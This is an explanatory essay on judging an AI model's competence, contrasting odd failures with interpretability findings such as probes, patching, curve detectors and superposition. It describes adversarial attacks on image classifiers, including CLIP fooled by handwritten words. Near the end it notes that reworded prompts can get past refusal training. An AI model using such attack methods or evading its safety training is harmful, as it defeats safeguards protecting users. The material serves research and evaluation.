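# How to weigh isolated failures against rich internal structure when judging a model's competence

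## The two kinds of evidence and how they conflict

An AI model's competence is its capacity to meet the standard of a task under favourable conditions. Researchers gather evidence of it by scoring the model's answers to set tasks and by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. These two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", and the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Yet for every model, a simple classifier trained on its internal states picked out the larger number more than 93 per cent of the time.

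Other models, most of them small, also miscount the letters in a word, the items in a list and the repetitions of an action in a video, even though researchers can recover the right count from their internal states. Larger models do better. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, got 94 per cent of the number comparisons right. But stronger models have also made odd mistakes. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots of November 2025 could count the Rs in "strawberry", by then a notorious question, but still made mistakes on misspellings of it and on invented words.

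### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights, which are the settings the model learned in training, stay the same.

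A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something. The activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the further that point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is active. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. The researchers who found it also checked that it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. Without that check, it could still have been a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks.

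A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, built probes for counting letters. They took the activation vector *h* at the last token of a word and trained a matrix *W* so that the position of the largest entry of *Wh* gave the number of times a chosen letter occurs. On words not used in training, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate at most layers. The models' own answers were tested on questions balanced between counts of one, two and three. Their accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and some models answered "1" nearly every time.

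Such a gap is easy to overinterpret. A probe shows that a tool trained for the purpose can extract the information, and Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how the models use what the probes found. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe learns from labelled examples while the model, in their test, got a single worked example. When they fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task), average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent, so some of the original gap came from a lack of practice. *RepProbe* (2026), the study of repeated actions in video, removes a different worry, that the probe does some of the computing itself. Its probe reads the same final state as the model's output layer, and also does so linearly, so any count it recovers was already in a form the output layer could have used.

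To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers turn to causal intervention: they change an internal state and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The team that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature forced it to ten times its normal maximum, and Claude, asked about its physical form, replied that it was the bridge. Datta and colleagues used a subtler method, activation patching. They ran a model on "The number of a's in apple is" (one) and again on "The number of a's in ada is" (two). Next they copied an activation from the apple run into the ada run and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards "one". With the preference for "one" expressed as a score, the effect of the patch is

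(patched score − ada score) ÷ (apple score − ada score).

A result of 1 means that the copied activation completely restored the apple answer, and 0 means that it made no difference. A negative result means that the component moves the output away from the right answer. One component in the final layer of the model Qwen2.5-3B had a negative result.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare the methods on one old test from child psychology. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while Maxi is out. Where will Maxi look? A model that answers "blue" may be tracking Maxi's belief, or it may have met the puzzle in its training data. A probe can show whether the activations keep Maxi's belief separate from the chocolate's real location. And if researchers shift the encoded belief from blue to green and the model then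 answers "green", the encoded belief probably has a part in producing the answer. van Duijn and colleagues rate this last kind of evidence as the strongest. It is also the scarcest, since it requires access to a model's weights, and most of it comes from small models doing narrow tasks.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts how Noam Chomsky, in 1965, distinguished a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge under limited memory, lapses of attention and slips of the tongue. A garbled sentence is therefore poor evidence that the speaker does not know the grammar.

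Chomsky's wording is awkward here because whether a language model "knows" anything is part of the dispute. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction between performance and competence without using "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition requires a mind, so both apply even to a pocket calculator, which is still competent at division when a dying battery makes it perform badly.

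Performance can be better or worse than a person's competence would suggest. A student can do well in an exam by cheating, or know the subject but do badly because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models nearly always question whether good scores reflect competence but take bad scores at face value. A model can have the competence being tested and still score badly, for example because of the demands of the answer format, a limit on computation or interference from another mechanism in the model.

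A clearer question or more room to work surely counts as "ideal conditions", but it is harder to say whether fine-tuning does. Because fine-tuning alters the weights, it could equally be described as bringing out a capacity the model already had or as adding a new one. The probe results of Yuchi and colleagues lend some support to the first description, since the comparison was already present in the activations, but they do not show that the model had any way to get from that comparison to the right answer before fine-tuning.

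### Three verdicts

Some researchers treat the failures as decisive. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it did not rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were all façade.

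Mancoridis and colleagues base their argument on how exams work. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, with one correct rule, *f\**. They argue that a short exam can test a person because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. There are therefore small sets of questions, called keystones, such that any human rule that agrees with *f\** on the keystone agrees with it everywhere. A model may go wrong in ways no person would, so it can pass the keystone while its rule still differs from *f\**. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still got 40 per cent of the tasks wrong when producing or editing an example,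 and a little over a quarter wrong when judging whether an example was valid.

These high rates are a serious reason not to trust a good definition. The formal definition is stricter than the data require, however, because a single wrong label is enough to make *f* differ from *f\**. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious version of the argument from failure in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a model has a capability, it should succeed robustly on the tasks for which that capability suffices, so a failure on one of them should lower our confidence that it has the capability. They add that this holds only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the capability. Their example is "strawberry", which may reach a model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the trouble lies more in perceiving the letters than in arithmetic. The probes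 of Datta and colleagues complicate that explanation, because in the models they tested, information about the letters survived the split into tokens and much of the damage came later.

Beckmann and Queloz argue for giving more weight to internal structure. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and look for it at three levels: concepts, which connect the many appearances of one thing; facts, which connect concepts; and principles, which connect facts. The bridge feature is their evidence for concepts. For principles, they cite a small model that other researchers trained on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the model memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on sums it had never seen, which a table of memorised answers could not do. The researchers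 found that it was treating numbers as rotations of a circle. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the view of language models as mere imitators of word patterns is "increasingly untenable".

On this view, a model can give a wrong answer even though it represents the right one internally. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) offers some of the better evidence, because it examines only cases where the model was wrong. In those cases, probes recovered the true count with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.96, while always guessing the most common count would have scored at most 0.26. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces one such error to a single model block that overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong one, though the analysis uses only one prompt per condition.

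But Beckmann and Queloz also concede that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, and that shallow ones can outweigh good ones. They cite work on a model with a circuit that processes the logic of syllogisms correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were silly, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

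This concession suggests that each side is right about a different claim. Van Duijn and colleagues, reviewing the evidence on language, find that models learn structure that mirrors aspects of the world but use it in ways that depend on surface statistics, so neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits. They draw a similar distinction for world models, meaning internal representations of how a domain is arranged and how it changes. In a weak sense, a model has one if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations. In a strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, causally affect behaviour and carry over to new situations. A model trained on Manhattan taxi rides, for instance, predicted the next turn almost perfectly but failed when the route included unlikely detours.

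This verdict seems right for the number comparisons, because the activations carry information about which number is larger, yet the models' answers are unreliable. But the verdict can end the argument without answering anyone's question. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answers still needs to know which claim matters for that decision.

### Two opposite biases

Anthropomorphic bias is the tendency to attribute human abilities to a model without good grounds, and probe results make it more likely. A probe result shows that a trained classifier can extract a variable, but describing this as the model "knowing more than it can say" suggests a person who can't quite recall a familiar word. Millière and Rathkopf, who are generally sympathetic to examining models' internals, warn that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does.

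Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error. It means judging a model by human standards without justifying them, and refusing to recognise competence that takes an unfamiliar form. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two versions: assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence, and dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. Rotating a circle is a strange way to add, but it works on sums the model has never seen, and they judge the method by that generality. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, but they object to requiring a model to work the way people do before it counts as competent.

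The potemkin argument is partly open to this charge. Its standard of correctness, agreement with *f\**, is defined without reference to humans. But the framework doesn't allow for slips, and a person who understands haiku will occasionally misjudge one. If we excuse the person's mistake as a performance error but count the model's as proof of misunderstanding, we hold them to different standards. The error rates that Mancoridis and colleagues report are too high for occasional slips to explain, so the objection is much stronger against a verdict based on one striking mistake.

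Judging a particular model takes seven steps, in this order:

1. State the claim: which competence, over which inputs and to what standard.
2. Check whether something outside that competence caused the failure.
3. Measure how far the failure extends.
4. Check whether the internal structure guides the model's behaviour.
5. Trace the failure to its cause inside the model.
6. Combine the findings into one judgement.
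7. Apply the judgement to the decision about safety that depends on it.

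## How image classifiers first raised the question

Years before ChatGPT, researchers argued over most of these steps when they debated image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs. A classifier takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and computes a score for every label on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers they debated were convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over the picture, layer after layer. By the mid-2010s, the best of them were nearly as accurate as people on standard test photographs. They also made mistakes that no person would make, but researchers who looked inside them found what seemed to be working detectors for curves, dogs and cars.

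### Three ways to fool a classifier

The earliest of the famous failures came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. If *x* is the picture, *f* the classifier, *l* the wrong label and *r* the change, the problem is to

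minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the change and every pixel has to stay within its normal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated one with a standard optimisation routine. It worked on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. One network, AlexNet, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked just like the originals. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues called such pictures adversarial examples.

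Random noise harms image classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. That explains how a network can do well on ordinary tests even though almost every input it classifies correctly is very close to one it gets wrong. Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. A smaller network misclassified 20.3 per cent of the digits altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors when the digits were altered with a larger amount of random noise instead.

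*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) demonstrated the opposite kind of mistake, in which a classifier confidently labels images that mean nothing to people. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps any that score higher for some label than the best so far. Against a digit classifier, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated single pixels, AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations.

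The patterned images had features of the objects they were classified as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had orange against the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the networks learn the parts of an object better than its overall arrangement. They also tried to prevent the fooling by retraining the digit classifier with the fooling images in a category of their own, but evolution kept producing new images that fooled it.

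A few years later Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely more on surface texture than on shape. They repainted pictures in the textures of others to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, and four networks labelled the same images. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. The team had used only objects and textures that all four networks could recognise separately, so the networks could process both cues.

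Next they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. This network classified by shape 81 per cent of the time, so the design of ResNet-50 does not prevent it from learning shape. The original network had learned much less about shape. Its top five guesses included the right label for only 16.4 per cent of the repainted pictures, compared with 92.9 per cent of ordinary ones.

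Of these failures, only the adversarial examples are mistakes by ordinary standards. The altered photograph still shows the same thing, so the new label is wrong. A fooling image has no right label, and AlexNet had no way to answer "none of these". A cat with elephant skin doesn't have a single right answer either, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants so. Their experiment found a difference in strategy between networks and people, which is a failure only if the task is to recognise things as people do, or to classify correctly when texture is misleading.

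### Curves, dogs and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation rises and falls with the input. In an early layer, the researchers found families of curve detectors. Each detector in a family responded to curves at a different angle, and together they covered the full circle.

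The researchers gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images generated to excite a detector as much as possible showed curves. The ImageNet photographs that excited it most had curves at the expected angle. It also responded to curves the researchers drew, though not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a picture, one detector gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. The other three arguments came from the network's weights. The connections into a detector add up evidence for short pieces of curve along an arc, which is a sensible way to find a longer curve. Later neurons that respond to circles and spirals use the detectors' output as one would expect. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow the same method, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

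InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads with a more elaborate circuit (a group of linked features and the weights between them). It has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two inhibit each other over several layers and then feed into neurons that respond to either. The circuit's neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, although detecting eyes, fur and snout in any order might have been enough to tell dogs from other things. This is evidence against the idea that such networks ignore how parts are arranged.

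Deeper in the network, a car detector combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another pure car detector. They called this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and suggested that it saves neurons with little downside as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. They also found single neurons that respond to unrelated things, including one for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

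Activation atlases, which Shan Carter and other researchers introduced in 2019, give a broader but shallower view. An atlas collects activations from a very large number of images, places similar ones close together on a map, and shows the kind of picture that produces the activations in each region. An atlas is good for surveying what a network distinguishes, but it does not establish how the network uses each distinction.

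None of this contradicts the failures. The seven arguments are about what normally makes a neuron fire, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a rare second cause, which is the kind of cause an adversarial search looks for. Szegedy and colleagues had already given another reason for caution in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They compared the pictures that most excited a single neuron with those that most excited a random mixture of neurons, and found that the pictures within each set seemed to share a theme. That result fits the view that features are directions in the activations, but it also makes similar-looking pictures rather weak evidence of what a neuron detects. The drawn curves and handwritten weights are much stronger evidence. The dog-head circuit had less of this support in 2020, since the team was still planning to test its account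 by editing the weights.

### Errors or unfamiliar patterns?

Until 2019 most researchers treated adversarial examples as some sort of glitch. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were responding to something real. By a feature they meant any pattern in the images that a function *f* can turn into a number, which is a wider sense than a direction in a model's activations. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a pattern is useful if

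average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0,

so that it tends to agree with the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change *δ* to each picture:

average of min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0.

A pattern can be useful for predicting the label without being robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

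To show that such patterns exist, they built a training set that looks wrong to people. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the normal pictures.
2. For each training picture they chose a new label, for instance "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They changed the picture very slightly, until the classifier labelled it "cat". To a person it was still plainly a dog.
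4. They put the altered picture into a new training set under the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on normal, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

When the team chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the normal pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for training on the original set. The labels in the new network's training set didn't match the visible contents of the pictures, so the small changes must have carried information that also holds for real photographs of cats.

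Gabriel Goh replied that faint traces of robust patterns might also have leaked into the altered pictures, and showed that these alone could yield a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment, which assigned new labels by a fixed rule (every dog became a "cat", for example), is less open to this objection. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats, which would lower its score, but the network trained on this version still got 43.7 per cent right.

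Preetum Nakkiran replied by building adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and from which a new network can't learn to classify normal pictures. These counterexamples show that some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, saying their result doesn't exclude other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the distinction explicit and calls samples that do not directly exploit non-robust patterns "adversarial bugs".

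People can sometimes see the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a perturbation made with one network looks like noise partly because each network adds its own noise. When the researchers averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same picture, recognisable shapes appeared, in one case a frog.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner objected in 2020 to the choice between bugs and features. A pattern can predict labels and still be an artefact of how a network processes images rather than a property of the objects in them. Lens flare, for example, comes from the camera, but it is good evidence of a bright light nearby if the viewer knows how lenses behave and doesn't mistake it for an object in the sky. By this argument, we need to know how the patterns arise, as well as how accurate they are on normal pictures,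 to decide whether they deserve scientific study. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which suggests that the patterns are not a quirk of one network, but they could still be an artefact that many networks share.

The mislabelled training set shows that many adversarial examples work by manipulating regularities the classifier has correctly learned. This rules out the strong reading that adversarial examples expose a classifier with no real grasp of regularities in its data. But a network that calls a picture of a dog "cat" because of a pattern that usually accompanies cats still gives the wrong answer and misuses good evidence, at least if its job is to say what the picture shows.

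### Fair comparisons between people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone takes up the other half of the problem, whether a strange answer reflects a lack of competence. Firestone draws on research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor control of their hands hides what they know. Firestone proposes three principles for testing machines just as fairly and supports each with an experiment.

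The first principle is to give machines human limits. A classifier receives the exact pixel values, whereas a person views the picture on a screen and through an eye that blurs much of it. Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and other researchers therefore made adversarial pictures that had to fool networks after being processed by a model of the human retina. To make the networks classify a cat as a dog under this constraint, the changes had to include features that also look doglike to people. People who saw the picture only briefly also classified it as a dog.

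The second approach is to put people under the same limits as the machine. AlexNet has to choose from its list of labels, while a person can describe a fooling image as black and white bars on a swirling background. Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to choose between the network's label and one or more others from the same list. People chose the network's label more often than chance. "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable answer when the alternatives are "bagel" and "starfish", and AlexNet's high confidence means only that the label scored far above the others.

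The third principle is that a fair test sometimes has to differ between people and networks. Ullman and colleagues had found that people recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested a different kind of vision, but those patches had been selected by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the network instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

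Some of these experiments give more reason than others to excuse the networks' failures. The retina study shows that people share some of the networks' susceptibility, but it used pictures made for the purpose, and Firestone does not expect it to explain all of our indifference to adversarial changes. People and networks can also agree on labels more often than chance and still disagree often. Firestone counts the repainted ImageNet as a case of fair testing too, because it made shape useful for the task. But the network that used shape was newly trained, so its success shows what the design can learn and is little evidence of a hidden competence in the network that used texture. The same doubt arose over fine-tuning in the number comparisons.

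Firestone's method can also confirm a failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All of them stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned other relations, such as whether two objects touch. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. The researchers ruled out visual acuity as the reason people did better. People and networks also chose between the same two answers, and the pictures gave neither group an advantage. Firestone therefore concludes that these particular networks lacked the ability. Language models need similar checks, adapted to their own constraints.

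### One neuron behind an ability and a failure

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, matches pictures with text, and it handled sketches, cartoons and statues much better than earlier classifiers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined its neurons and found some that respond to an idea in many forms. The best known fires for a photograph of a spider, for the comic-book hero Spider-Man and for an image of the written word "spider". This kind of internal structure makes a model look competent because the neuron responds to what the photograph, the drawing and the name have in common.

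CLIP's neurons can respond to both images and text, which is also a weakness. One neuron responds to finance, including both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. OpenAI reports that making this neuron fire caused CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat". Handwriting in an ordinary photograph can often fool the model too, so the attack requires only a pen and paper.

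If a neuron fires equally for a thing and for its name, a later step that relies on that neuron alone cannot determine which of them is in the picture. CLIP is competent at connecting words with things, but that same connection causes errors when the task is to name the object and ignore the writing. Here the internal structure is evidence of competence, but it also explains the failure and suggests where else to look for it. For example, someone who had found the finance neuron first could have guessed that dollar signs would cause errors.

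A search for neurons can also miss a skill that the model has. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the network stores the information in a more complicated form.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

Recent work suggests that one way of storing features produces both abilities and adversarial examples. Suppose that a layer represents feature *i* by a direction *v<sub>i</sub>* and that *a<sub>i</sub>* is how active the feature is. Reading off feature *j* gives

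*a<sub>j</sub>* + Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* (*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*), summed over every other feature *i*.

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from the other features, and it vanishes only if their directions are at right angles to *v<sub>j</sub>*. With more features than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An ordinary picture might fully activate two of them, which adds a harmless 0.2 to the reading for "cat". An adversary who activates all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, which is as much as an actual cat would add.

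In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability to adversarial changes generally rose with it. Training the networks on adversarial examples, which makes them more robust, reduced superposition. They found signs of this second effect in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a separate tool could break the activations down into features. Nobody has a way to control superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

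They also offer a new explanation of the mislabelled training set. If an adversarial change activates interfering mixtures of useful features, a new network trained on the altered pictures can learn those features and use them to classify normal pictures. The idea is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by predicting the attacks on a toy classifier. They used the overlaps between features to calculate which small change would do the most damage. A standard attack program that did not use this calculation found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random changes scored 0). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.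 The overlaps also accounted for whether attacks on one network worked on another. Attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time when the training data forced both networks to arrange their features in the same way, and 5 per cent of the time when it left the arrangement free.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, and narrowed the layer just before the labels. An attack that turned a truck into a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. With ten classes and only two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7 per cent accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer,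 the correlation was 0.14 under the mildest setting of a common training penalty on large weights and reached 0.79 under stronger ones. Interference in the last layer can therefore cause adversarial examples on its own, but it is probably a minor cause in many ordinary classifiers, though interference in earlier layers could also contribute. Stevinson and colleagues present interference as a complement to the older explanations.

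If superposition does turn out to matter in large networks, there will be a tradeoff between robustness and how much a network can represent, because a network can avoid interference by storing fewer features. Adversarial examples would then not be evidence against rich internal structure, since a network would be vulnerable partly because it stored so many features. Interference might also explain failures outside vision, such as those of the model trained on Manhattan taxi rides.

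### What the dispute settled

The dispute discredited the idea that a network that makes a bizarre error must have learned nothing. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in every network they tried, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the claim in its title. Because good and bad classifiers share this weakness, it does little to distinguish them. The dispute also discredited the idea that rich internal structure proves competence. InceptionV1's curve detectors and CLIP's Spider-Man neuron are among the clearest structures found inside a network, but neither guarantees a correct label.

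Researchers still disagree about what causes most adversarial examples in ordinary networks, and whether non-robust patterns are knowledge, artefacts or a mixture of the two. Part of the disagreement was over which task a model was supposed to be competent at. ResNet-50's top-five score of 92.9 per cent supports the claim that it is competent at labelling photographs like those in ImageNet, but a single adversarial example is enough to show that it cannot correctly label every photograph whose contents a person could still recognise.

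## Stating which claim about competence is being judged

Whether "ResNet-50 can label photographs" is true depends on what "can" means. A claim that a model can do X may mean any of the following:

- Possibility: the model does X under some conditions.
- Reliability: the model usually does X over a stated range of inputs.
- Guarantee: the model never fails at X on any input in a stated set.
- Method: the model does X in a particular way, for instance by recognising shapes instead of textures.

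People who argue about a model's failures often attack one of these claims while their opponents defend another.

### How the evidence bears on each claim

Suppose a model has answered 950 of 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly and then gets a very easy one wrong. Its success rate falls from 95 per cent to 94.9 per cent, which barely weakens the claim that it is reliable, however silly the mistake looks. The failure would matter more if it came on the model's first question and the tester had picked that question at random, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time gets its first question wrong only one time in 20. But famous failures are rarely picked at random. People share them because they are odd, and nobody counts the attempts that went well.

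The failure does not refute the possibility claim, because a clearer prompt or more room for working might have produced the right answer. To reject a possibility claim, a tester has to try many conditions without success, and even then someone may come up with a better prompt.

The same mistake refutes a guarantee, despite the 950 earlier successes, if the question belonged to the stated set and the tester marked the answer correctly. Adversarial examples refuted a guarantee about image classifiers in this way.

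How a failure affects a method claim depends on what the method predicts. When a classifier labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant, this is evidence against the claim that it relies on shape and for the claim that it relies on texture. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give an example from language in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Other researchers suspected that it was using three shortcuts, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote questions on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT's performance dropped. Those failures were good evidence about BERT's method because the researchers had predicted them.

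Internal findings help most with method claims, as long as researchers have shown that the model uses what they found. They also give some support to possibility claims. In the models that Yuchi and colleagues tested, a probe could read off which of two numbers was larger, so a better prompt might get those models to answer correctly, although they may have no way of turning that information into an answer. Such a finding is weak evidence of reliability, because another mechanism may override the good one most of the time. It can't establish a guarantee unless it covers everything that affects the output, but it can help refute one by suggesting which inputs to try, as CLIP's finance neuron suggested trying dollar signs.

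| Claim | One failure | One internal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Leaves it standing | Makes it somewhat more likely |
| Reliability | Barely changes it | Barely changes it |
| Guarantee | Refutes it | Cannot usually prove it, but may show where to look for a failure |
| Method | Counts for or against it, depending on what the method predicts | Supports it strongly if the model uses what researchers found |

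### What it means for a model to try

A possibility claim is too easy to satisfy if taken literally. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing a correct answer to any question, but almost nobody would say that it can answer questions. A language model can also be right by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply "57" is correct but is no evidence that the model can add.

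Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional account of capability. A model is able to do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions when it tries to do X. These conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing each output token and the way the text is split into tokens.

"Trying" here does not imply that the model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at X if being directed at X is the best explanation of it, and Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test with two parts:

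1. If we change something that matters to the task, the output should change. A model that is adding should stop answering "57" when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34.
2. If we change something that doesn't matter, the output should stay the same. The answer should still be "57" when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

The model told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer may change when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". An evaluator who follows this account discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures success among the rest.

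This separates a model that can't do something from one that won't. Companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech, for example, and leaves its ability to do so intact when it tries. That would explain why a cleverly worded prompt can get around the training.

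One objection to the account uses an imaginary case in which such training works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets the model to try to produce hate speech. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet it seems wrong to say that the model can produce it. Philosophers raised the same problem for conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin reply that the account could also require a suitable action to be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs that would count as performing the action. This gives the right answer in the imaginary case, but it makes ability a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how improbable an output must be before the model counts as unable to produce it.

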